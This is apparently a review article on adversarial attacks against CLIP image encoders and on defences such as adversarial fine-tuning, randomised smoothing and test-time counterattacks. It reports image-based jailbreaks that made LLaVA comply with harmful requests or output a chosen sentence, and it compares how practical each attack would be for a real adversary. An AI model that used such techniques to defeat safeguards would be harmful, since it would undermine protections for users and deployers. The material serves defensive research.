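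| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

The protection extends to systems built on CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000-step attacks to try to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with TeCoA-4 or FARE-4.

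Adversarial fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, especially those unlike ImageNet's. TeCoA-4, a fine-tuned version, identified car models with 37.9% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP. On satellite images, another fine-tuned version, FARE-4, scored 18.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original.

Researchers still evaluate newer defences mainly at these budgets. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that, at 1/255, FARE kept an average accuracy of 30.9% on 15 datasets outside its training data, compared with 7.9% for standard CLIP. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) uses 4/255, and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses both budgets. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the defence to CLIP's text encoder, but this wouldn't directly address changes to an image's colour or lighting.

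Even within the budget, models called "robust CLIP" vary widely in robustness. *Diversifying Counterattacks* tested versions fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. On ImageNet at 4/255, TeCoA-4 scored 3.1% and FARE-4 scored 0.8%, compared with 44.3% and 33.3% in the table above. The training data may not explain the whole gap, because the original CLIP model was also weaker, with 59.7% accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

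### Difficult photographs

Jia and colleagues audited 22 vision-language models, including six robust CLIP models, four trained with FARE and two with TeCoA. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, the collection of natural adversarial examples, and 31.6% on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Standard CLIP did better on both, but it was also far from robust, scoring low on images from the prompt search. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every test.

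Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP models can "amplify natural adversarial vulnerabilities". The audit found that fine-tuned models recognise difficult images less well, but it used fixed sets of photographs, ImageNet-A and RTA-100. It didn't test how the models would perform against someone who designs images to fool them.

The comparison also combines models without controlling for their size. *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* (2024) reports that standard CLIP scores 23.8% on ImageNet-A with a ResNet-50 encoder and 47.2% with ViT-B/16. Robust CLIP's 34.17% lies between the two. A different mix of encoders could therefore create or hide a gap between two families of models. A fair comparison would pair each robust encoder with the CLIP model it was fine-tuned from.

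### Does lower accuracy explain the drop?

Robust CLIP may do worse on difficult photographs because it is a weaker classifier overall. Jia and colleagues argue against this explanation, describing the models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as comparable. Schlarmann and colleagues' results allow a more careful test because they cover the same ViT-L/14 encoder before and after fine-tuning.

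They leave out ImageNet-A but include two other sets of unusual images of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. The table shows the change in accuracy from standard CLIP, in percentage points, when the images are not attacked.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA-2 | +5.3 | −7.8 | −1.2 |
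| FARE-2 | −0.7 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | +0.3 | −13.6 | −5.4 |
| FARE-4 | −4.5 | −7.7 | −2.9 |

TeCoA-4 is almost exactly as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet but 13.6 points less accurate on ImageNet-R. A drop in ImageNet accuracy therefore can't explain the loss, but ImageNet is a poor measure of general ability for a model fine-tuned on its labels. TeCoA-4 also lost an average of 18.9 points across the 13 other datasets, which suggests that training on ImageNet labels made the encoder more specialised.

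Specialisation and the training budget both contribute to the loss. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 4/255, with the same images and method, lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 5.8 points for TeCoA and 5.3 for FARE. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5.0 and 3.8 points respectively, so most of the additional loss on ImageNet-R looks like a general decline rather than a particular weakness on unusual images.

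Lower accuracy across many kinds of images, not just on ImageNet, therefore probably explains much of the audit's result. A useful control would be to fine-tune CLIP on the same ImageNet images without attacking them. If that model also did badly on ImageNet-A, the fine-tuning data would be the main problem, and a more varied training set might reduce the damage.

FARE-2 shows that the damage can be small. It lost less than one point of accuracy on ImageNet and 2.4 points on ImageNet-R, and it matched CLIP on sketches. Its accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 0.0% to 46.1%. That is a good trade for someone who expects attacks with faint pixel patterns.

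### Larger changes and patches

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. To make the patterns transfer between models, they optimised each one on a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders, favouring the encoders that were hardest to fool at each step. None of the encoders used for testing was in the pool.

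They made three kinds of pattern. One had an L-infinity budget of 12/255, one had an L2 budget, and one was a patch, which concentrates the changes in one part of the picture. The table shows the share of each model's original accuracy that the attack removed, averaged over eight datasets. The undefended column averages nine encoders.

| Pattern | Undefended | FARE-2 | TeCoA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
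| L-infinity | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| L2 | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot against the L-infinity pattern, partly against the L2 pattern and not at all against the patch. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the patch removed 88.8% of FARE-2's accuracy, leaving the model no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models remain vulnerable because their training covered only L-infinity attacks.

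The L-infinity result makes the robust encoders look safer than they are, because Huang and colleagues didn't design the pattern for FARE-2. The pattern removed only 5.9% of FARE-2's accuracy on ImageNet, even though its budget was six times the encoders' training budget. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked FARE-2 directly, a budget of only 4/255 removed about 78% of its accuracy, lowering it from 74.2% to 16.6%.

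The patch result is more worrying because the patch succeeded without access to the robust encoders, and an attacker with their weights should do at least as well. The result is also the closest evidence on how robust CLIP might respond to the triangle of coloured light, which, like the patch, strongly changes a small area. However, the patch is the more powerful attack because it can contain any pattern, while the triangle has a single colour and a simple outline.

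Some protection extends beyond the training budget when the attacker has full access. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, running the attack separately for each encoder. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when it used standard CLIP. It complied with 14 when it used TeCoA-4 and 15 when it used FARE-4, about the same as with an unaltered image. At 64/255, the counts rose to 36 for standard CLIP and 23 for each robust encoder. They warn that stronger attacks may reveal less protection.

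### What an attack on a robust encoder looks like

*Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) shows that attacks on robust encoders also produce a different kind of image. Yang and Zhou attacked ViT-B/32 versions of CLIP, FARE and TeCoA at budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255. Each attack moved an image's embedding towards the text for a chosen wrong class and away from the text for the true class.

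They then showed the attacked images to an ordinary ResNet-50, which was not used in the attack. The table gives the share of images for which the chosen wrong class was among ResNet-50's top five guesses out of 1,000 classes. There were 300 attacked images for each encoder and budget.

| Budget | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 16/255 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 12.3% |
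| 64/255 | 1.3% | 19.0% | 29.3% |

These figures show how often the attack added something that an independent model recognises as the wrong class. They aren't attack success rates, because the study doesn't report how often the attacks changed the labels given by CLIP, FARE or TeCoA. Attacks on standard CLIP almost never added anything recognisable as the wrong class, even at 64/255, when each pixel value could change by a quarter of the full range. Attacks on robust encoders did so much more often. Two other adversarially fine-tuned encoders gave similar results, with 26% and 21% at the largest budget. SigLIP, which had no adversarial training, had a rate of 1.3%, close to that of standard CLIP.

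When each encoder scored the images made to attack it at 4/255, the average cosine with the wrong class was 0.43 for standard CLIP, 0.24 for FARE and 0.19 for TeCoA. CLIP's average was higher than the score it usually gives a genuine match. At 64/255, the averages were 0.49, 0.38 and 0.32. Standard CLIP gave the wrong descriptions the highest scores, even though the images made to attack it contained the least evidence that another model could recognise.

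This supports the case that adversarial fine-tuning helps. To move a robust encoder towards "dog", an attacker seems to need changes that also move another classifier at least somewhat towards "dog". Such changes are more likely to be visible and to leave people unsure of the true label.

The same property could also help attackers. An image that contains recognisable features of the wrong class should transfer better to other models, so robust encoders may be useful surrogates for building attacks. Yang and Zhou cite earlier work that found attacks transferred better when built on adversarially trained models.

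The evidence has limits. Yang and Zhou had set a threshold score using images blended half and half with real photographs of the target class. No encoder's average score reached this threshold of 5.37, although TeCoA came close with 5.24 at 64/255. A repeat measurement put the threshold at 4.65, which TeCoA would have passed. Yang and Zhou also didn't ask people what the images showed, and they couldn't confirm the budget used to train their copy of FARE. The encoders may also differ in ways other than adversarial training.

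### The precedent from ImageNet classifiers

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to test whether training against small pixel changes protects a model from other attacks. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers against one kind of attack and tested them on others, including fog, snow, elastic warping and changes made inside a compressed JPEG file.

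The score compares a model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by models trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the two are equal. The table shows the effect of L-infinity training on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Unforeseen attacks |
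|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L-infinity training at 4/255 tripled the score on unforeseen attacks. Training at 32/255 improved the L-infinity score further but lost part of that gain, so a researcher who measured only L-infinity robustness would have chosen the model that did worse on unforeseen attacks. Kang and colleagues got better results from L2 training, which reached 50.7 on unforeseen attacks and helped substantially with all of them except fog.

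In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark and tested newer models on the full ImageNet. The table compares the models' average accuracy on eight attacks with their accuracy on two of these, snow and kaleidoscope. The snow attack adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes. The kaleidoscope attack covers the picture with coloured polygons and adjusts their colours and edges.

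| Model | L-infinity training | All eight | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 10.0% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 4/255 | 22.3% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base | 4/255 | 25.8% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 19.2% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 27.7% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, had the best average even though it had no adversarial training. This resembles the audit's finding that SigLIP 2 was more reliable than robust CLIP. A better base model can protect as well as adversarial training does, at least against attacks outside the training budget.

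The three adversarially trained models did better against snow than against coloured polygons, while the two large models without such training did the opposite. The large models also differ in size and training data, so adversarial training may not explain the difference. But if the pattern holds for CLIP, fine-tuning would help more against the rain attack, which adds many small marks, than against the triangle of light.

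### Colour and diffusion attacks

The most direct evidence on colour is discouraging, though it comes from a small classifier. Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour shifts did almost as much damage to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network as to an ordinary VGG16. Colour shifts are smooth and lack the fine patterns that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore.

The closest result for diffusion attacks comes from NatADiff, whose images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet 65.3% of the time. That is close to NatADiff's average transfer rate of 64.3%, which suggests that the training gave little protection. But the ResNet isn't a CLIP model, and it dates from the early years of adversarial training. The 65.3% probably also includes many images that the ResNet would have mislabelled without an attack.

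*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* argues that developers should use adversarial fine-tuning sparingly on models like CLIP because it reduces what their embeddings can express. The accuracy lost on satellite images and car models supports that advice when an attacker is more likely to recolour or relight a picture than to add faint noise. Users would then give up accuracy on ordinary images for a benefit that nobody has yet demonstrated.

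Fine-tuning may still help against some diffusion attacks. AdvDiff's images are often ordinary generated pictures with a faint pattern added, which is close to what TeCoA and FARE train CLIP to resist. To fool a fine-tuned model, an attacker would have to strengthen the guidance. Judging by Yang and Zhou's results, the stronger gradient from a robust encoder would start to add visible features of the wrong class, as NatADiff does deliberately. The attack might still work, but more of its images would no longer show the original object.

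## What do certificates and test-time defences still guarantee?

A certificate for CLIP still guarantees that a small enough pixel change won't alter the label. Colour, lighting and diffusion attacks usually change an image far more than the certificate covers. Test-time defences, which check or clean each image as it arrives, have no proven guarantee. Most of them rely on traces that small pixel attacks leave, and a recoloured, relit or generated image probably lacks them.

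That last point is mostly inference, because the test-time defences below were built for small-budget attacks and their published tests use the same kind. The most direct evidence comes from Nie and colleagues, whose blur-based defence did almost nothing to stop the colour-curve attack they ran on CLIP.

### How randomised smoothing works

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a provable guarantee. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the top label has a probability p above one half under this noise, no change with an L2 distance below R can alter the answer:

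R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the attacker can't change enough votes to change the prediction, whichever classifier is used.

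The defender has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius. Even if 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993. At σ = 0.5, that caps the radius at about 1.6. A larger σ raises the cap, but the extra noise also hides the object and lowers p.

### How far the attacks move an image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Adding 0.1 to every value brightens the image and puts it at an L2 distance of 0.1 × √150,528, or 38.8, from the original, which is about 33 times the certified radius in the example.

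The table compares other changes against the same radius. The distances for the three named attacks are calculated from their typical change per pixel value, given earlier, and the size of this image.

| Change | L2 distance | Multiple of 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 4/255 | 6.1 | 5 |
| ObjectAdv, last five steps | 15 | 13 |
| Triangle over 5% of the image, changing each value there by 0.25 | 22 | 19 |
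| Brightening by 0.1 | 38.8 | 33 |
| Adversarial Content Attack | 49 | 42 |
| Natural Color Fool | 72 | 62 |

The certificate stays true but doesn't apply to any of these images, so the smoothed classifier may still label them correctly but isn't guaranteed to. To certify a distance of 38.8 at p = 0.99, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of σ = 16.7. That is almost 17 times the full range from black to white, and nobody could see the object through it.

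The radius doesn't cover even the usual small-budget attack (first row of the table). If an attacker changes every value equally, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of less than 1/255 per value.

A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker recolours a photo of a cat and the smoothed classifier labels the result "dog", the defender's certificate may prove that the label stays "dog" within a radius of 1.16 of the recoloured picture.

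### Smoothing applied to CLIP

CLIP classifies noisy images poorly, so smoothing it directly gives weak certificates. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy before CLIP ViT-B/32 labels it. Smoothing adds noise to the pixels, which rules out latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. They used the part of a text-to-image system that enlarges small images, reasoning that it tends to reconstruct existing content rather than invent more.

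This component takes two inputs, a noisy image and a low-resolution guide, each with a stated noise level. Choi and colleagues used the same noisy image for both but overstated the guide's noise level by a factor of 1.8. With σ = 0.5, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 distance of 1.0 from 8.4% to 17.6%. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated distance.

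They then generated reference pictures from the class names and used them to fine-tune both the denoiser and CLIP. The final results, in per cent, are:

| Model and test | L2 distance 0.5 | L2 distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP smoothed directly, ImageNet, certified | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| CLIP with denoiser, ImageNet, certified | 34.2 | 20.6 |
| CLIP with denoiser, eight other datasets, certified | 44.5 | 31.4 |
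| CLIP with denoiser, ImageNet, under attack | 42.6 | 31.4 |
| TeCoA, ImageNet, under attack | 26.0 | 12.3 |

The certified figures are lower bounds on accuracy against any attack within the stated distance. On ImageNet they are higher than TeCoA's accuracy against one particular attack. Accuracy on unattacked images fell only slightly, from 58.2% for plain CLIP to 57.6% with the defence set up for a distance of 0.5. Certified accuracy was much lower on satellite images, at 11.0% for a distance of 0.5 and 5.0% for 1.0.

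### Certificates for brightness, rotation and colour

A certificate can use measures other than pixel distance, such as brightness. To certify brightness, the defender brightens or darkens each copy by a random amount, the same for every pixel, instead of adding separate noise to each pixel. The same formula then gives the largest brightness shift that can't change the label. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.23, which covers the brightening by 0.1. A shift of 0.23 is an L2 distance of about 90 in pixel space. The radius can be that large because the guarantee covers only one direction of change out of 150,528.

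This works because two brightness shifts combine into a single shift. If the attacker brightens a photograph by 0.1, the defender can restore it by darkening it by 0.1. In a real image file, however, pixel values can't exceed white, so brightening destroys detail in the brightest areas and darkening won't restore it. Rotation also introduces error, because each turn blends neighbouring pixels. Two small turns therefore don't exactly equal one large turn, and a valid certificate has to bound the difference.

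Some colour attacks allow an even simpler guarantee. Hosseini and Poovendran's attack changes hue and saturation but keeps the value channel, so it can't affect a classifier that takes only that channel as input. Similarly, a classifier that takes only lightness as input is immune to ColorFool, apart from rounding. But such a classifier couldn't use colour to tell a lemon from a lime. Colour curves and Natural Color Fool can also change lightness, so they would still work against it.

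This kind of certificate doesn't cover the scene attacks, even though they have only six to 12 settings, because making two changes in a row isn't the same as making one change with the settings added together. Adding a random triangle of light to a photograph that already has the attacker's triangle gives a picture with two triangles, not one triangle in a new place. Relighting a relit photograph isn't the same as relighting it once, and turning an object reveals sides that the submitted photograph doesn't show. A certificate for these attacks would need a different kind of proof, one that bounds CLIP's scores over every allowed setting and starts from the altered image, since the defender has only that image.

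For the triangle, the defender could adapt certificates for adversarial patches. Some of these classify many copies of an image, each with a different region masked, and require at least one mask to cover the whole patch. The largest triangle fits in a circle whose diameter is 40% of the image's shorter side, so masks large enough to cover it would also hide many objects.

### Certificates for a generator's latent

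A defender could also try to certify every picture that a generator G makes from latents near z:

f(G(z′)) = f(G(z)) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ r

One way to certify against latent-space attacks is to add noise to the latent instead of the pixels and take a majority vote over the resulting classifications, but the distances are still a problem. Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 values, and Adversarial Content Attack can move each one by up to 0.1, for an L2 distance of up to 12.8. Certifying that distance at p = 0.99 would take noise with σ = 5.5. The starting latent's own standard deviation is about 1, so very little of the original picture would remain.

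Another way is to bound the outputs of the generator and classifier over the whole region. These bounds get looser with each layer, and a diffusion model runs a large network dozens of times.

Either certificate would cover only images from that one generator, so an attacker could use another. The defender would also need to find the latent behind a submitted photograph, and inversion is only approximate. The whole region would also have to share one true label. If some latents within r turn the cat into a dog, certifying that the label stays "cat" would guarantee that the classifier mislabels the dog images.

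### Purification with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification adds noise to a suspicious image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks the attacker's pattern, and the model redraws the fine detail. The method resembles Choi and colleagues' pipeline but omits the vote, so it provides no certificate.

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for DiffPure, a well-known purification method. On ImageNet, DiffPure had 44.4% accuracy under attack at 4/255 and 71.2% on unattacked images. A purification method built on the image generator DALL-E 2, with no ImageNet training, had 9.0% and 31.2%. DiffPure is also slow, taking 2.22 seconds for one small CIFAR-10 image, more than 6,000 times as long as CLIP needs to classify it.

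Noise hides fine patterns much better than broad changes. Suppose an attacker shifts a colour by 0.1 across a whole region, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a single pixel, the noise is 2.5 times as large as the shift. Averaging over a block of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.016 but leaves the shift at 0.1, more than six times as large. A denoiser can therefore recover the attacker's colour along with the rest of the scene. The same should be true of a shadow, a lamp or a turned object.

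Purification is even less likely to change an image that came from a diffusion model, because it moves images towards pictures that are probable under the model, and a generated image is usually one of those already. NatADiff's time-travel sampling similarly adds and removes noise in rounds while the image is being generated, though the attacker keeps applying guidance during them. Visible features of the wrong class that survive those rounds would probably survive purification too.

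AdvDiff's images are probably more vulnerable, because many of them are ordinary generated images with a faint pattern on top. A defender could also add more noise so that the diffusion model redraws more of the image. That might remove the features that mislead CLIP, but it might also replace the object.

### CLIPure and the probability of an embedding

CLIPure purifies CLIP's embedding of an image instead of its pixels. It relies on an adversarial image having an embedding that would be improbable for a normal image, and moves that embedding step by step towards more probable ones. CLIPure-Diff estimates the probability with a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings. CLIPure-Cos estimates it from the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of the unfinished sentence "a photo of a".

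In a later appendix, Zhang and colleagues explain that a programming mistake caused their original results, including 72.6% accuracy for CLIPure-Cos on ImageNet at 4/255. Their software didn't track gradients through the purification steps, so the white-box attacks followed the wrong directions. With Square Attack, which needs no gradients, they found that CLIPure-Cos scored 3.32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The method had barely purified anything, because its very large steps swung the embedding from side to side and, after an even number of steps, left it close to where it started.

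CLIPure-Diff kept an average accuracy of about 59% across 13 datasets against Square Attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA, an attack that replaces missing gradients with an approximation. The claim in the appendix's summary that this version is "exceedingly robust" is true at most against attackers who can't use gradients.

Even the black-box comparison can't show that CLIPure-Diff beats adversarial fine-tuning, because it probably used ordinary CLIP by mistake in place of FARE and TeCoA. Both are listed with the same accuracy on unattacked images as CLIPure-Cos on every dataset. On car models, for example, TeCoA scores 80.08%, although another table in the same paper gives it 37.9%.

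CLIPure may have little to correct in recoloured or generated images, because their embeddings may not be improbable. Zhang and colleagues found that small pixel attacks give the wrong class an abnormally high cosine similarity. But a picture of a cat in fog can fool CLIP with normal scores for both "dog" and "cat". Generated pictures that look like photographs should also have fairly normal embeddings. Zhang and colleagues mention an attack in latent space among their tests but give no result for it.

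### Test-time counterattack and weak noise

Test-time counterattack, introduced in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, uses a different signal. The defender adds weak random noise n to the image x and measures how far CLIP's embedding φ moves, relative to its length:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

When random noise is added to attacked images, their embeddings move unusually little, which the paper calls "false stability". It argues that projected gradient descent has already pushed the image along the pixel directions to which the encoder responds most, and that random noise has only a tiny component in those directions. The argument is informal, but measurements on 16 datasets show the effect.

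If τ is below 0.2, the defender counterattacks by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 to move the image's embedding as far as possible from its current position. This needs no label or training. If τ is higher, the defender adds only the weak noise.

The counterattack raised average accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 39.2% at an attack budget of 1/255, and from 0.1% to 20.6% at 4/255. It also lowered accuracy on unattacked images in some datasets. On ImageNet, that accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4%, and to 34.0% with the longer counterattack used against the larger budget.

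These tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. The paper describes how an informed attacker could include the counterattack in the optimisation, but it doesn't measure the result.

A uniform hue shift probably wouldn't trigger the counterattack. The attacker finds the shift by trying random colours rather than following the encoder's gradient, so there's no obvious reason for the embedding to become falsely stable. The same reasoning applies to attacks using lamps, rain or object poses. AdvDiff's faint patterns do come from the victim's gradient, so they are more likely to produce this false stability. If a recoloured image did trigger the defence, changes of 4/255 couldn't restore its original colours, but they might correct the label by luck when the wrong class leads by a narrow margin.

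*Diversifying Counterattacks* adds random sideways steps to the counterattack to explore more directions. It also replaces τ with the average change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies of the image. The paper describes a small change as a sign of a clean image, but its formula gives such images the strongest counterattack, as the original method would. Both methods assume an attack with a fixed pixel budget.

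### Drift gating and strong noise

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Beyond False Stability* that stronger noise reverses the signal. The embeddings of attacked images then move further than those of clean images, and the difference is much clearer. Malik and colleagues suggest that a pixel attack traps the embedding in a small, fragile region, and that weak noise leaves it there while strong noise pushes it out, back towards the embeddings of normal images.

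Their defence, drift gating, adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and measures the movement, or drift. If the drift is above a threshold, it applies an existing defence such as the counterattack. Otherwise CLIP classifies the original image. Compared with the weak-noise test, this raised the counterattack's accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2%, averaged over eight datasets, while accuracy under attack at 4/255 stayed at about 70%. The gate left 90% of clean images untouched.

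Many small pixel attacks were so fragile that random noise alone undid them. Adding noise of up to 48/255 to every image raised accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 60.5%. A recoloured photograph has no such fragile pattern and stays recoloured after the noise, so its embedding should drift about as far as an ordinary photograph's, and the gate should stay closed.

Malik and colleagues used changes of colour and geometry, instead of noise, as the defender's probe. Their results show that an image with a small pixel attack drifts further when the defender recolours or distorts it, but not what happens when the attack itself recolours the image.

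Malik and colleagues included ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial examples, in their tests and counted its unmodified photographs as clean images. The gate is supposed to leave clean images alone, so when it works perfectly, CLIP's errors on those photographs remain.

The signal also nearly disappears in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, including FARE. Attacked and clean images drift by similar amounts in those models, so a defender can't simply add the gate to a robust encoder.

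Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, combine the two noise levels by subtracting the drift at 4/255 from the drift at 32/255. Their full defence raised average accuracy against AutoAttack at 1/255 from 0.07% to 56.86%. They state that they are defending against imperceptible changes, and there is no evident reason to expect a larger change to produce the same difference in drift.

An attacker who can query the defended system may not need to know which signal the defence uses. The attacks that search over lamps, rain, triangles and poses need only the model's scores. If the system returns scores, the attacker can run the same search on CLIP and its defence together and keep any images that succeed against the combination.

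## Which of these attacks could a real adversary use?

The easiest attack on CLIP is to write a misleading word on the object or picture, which requires no computer or access to the model. Searches over colours, lamps or triangles of light are also practical if the system reveals its predictions, or if the attacker can guess which public version of CLIP it uses. A brief literature search found no documented case of anyone using these methods to evade a deployed CLIP system.

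### What each attack requires

The table compares the main attacks. A "low" computing cost means running only the classifier, without an image generator.

| Attack | Access needed | Queries | Computing cost | What the attacker controls | Must it look untouched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel change | Weights of the victim or a similar model | None | Under a second on ResNet-50 | Image file | Yes |
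| Uniform colour shift | Predicted label | Up to 1,000 | Low | Image file | No |
| Relighting | Scores | Up to 4,000 | About 40 minutes | Image file | No |
| Triangle of light | Scores | About 10,000 | Low | Image file, or the object and a lamp | No |
| Diffusion editing or generation | Weights of the victim or a similar model | None | About 5 to 125 seconds | Image file | No, but it should look natural |
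| Written word | None | None | None | Image file or object | No |
| Infrared patch | Image embeddings | About 5,000 patch designs | One search, then free reuse | Clothing | No |

Limiting queries does little to protect a system built on a public encoder. OpenAI and the OpenCLIP project have published their models' weights, so an attacker can run the whole search on their own computer and upload only the result. The attack may still fail if the system uses a different encoder from the attacker's. The poses found with OpenCLIP transferred well to OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but InSUR's generated vehicles often failed to fool other CLIP encoders.

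### Do attackers need to hide their changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most research on defences studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. They distinguished five kinds of attack by what the attacker may submit:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
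- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as its content survives.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit anything that looks like a real input to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit anything with the required content, such as any picture of a cat.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything at all.

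Research on small-budget attacks mostly assumes that changes must be hard to notice. Gilmer and colleagues' main counterexample is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream, so they tolerate a cropped picture or a wide border. According to Gilmer and colleagues, such attacks are used in practice and commonly involve large changes, such as filming a television screen. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a person needs the victim to be recognisable, but doesn't need the pictures to look unedited.

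*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it still unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision models.

Research on CLIP supports Gilmer and colleagues' argument, since some of the most damaging changes are easy to see. Natural-looking diffusion edits are worth the extra effort mainly when someone who might object, such as a human moderator, also sees the image.

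### Do attackers compute gradients?

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), a collaboration between industry and academia, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues questioned the usual methods as well as the budget. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify any attacker who had used gradients to build a real-world attack.

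*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders don't have the weights of a deployed network intrusion detector and that such systems aren't designed to answer their queries. These obstacles are weaker for CLIP. Anyone can download its weights, and anyone who can upload a picture can test an upload filter, although the filter may reveal only whether it accepted the picture.

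An attacker can also use trial and error instead of gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. The searches over lamps and triangles of light work in much the same way.

Lacking the weights is a bigger handicap for small pixel attacks. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked CLIP ViT-B/16 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Iterative attacks with full access lowered its ImageNet accuracy from about 67% to 0%, while two attacks that estimated the gradient from the model's outputs lowered it to about 43%. The triangle attack also uses only outputs, but it left OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 11% accuracy. The models and photographs differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that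 an attacker without the weights would do better with a visible change.

Apruzzese and colleagues' finding is therefore better evidence of what attackers have needed to do than of what they can do. It is also weak evidence that nobody uses gradients, because an investigator can't always tell from an image how someone made it.

### Is a small budget a useful minimum?

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a small budget is precise and easy to check, and that a model that fails even within that budget isn't robust anywhere.

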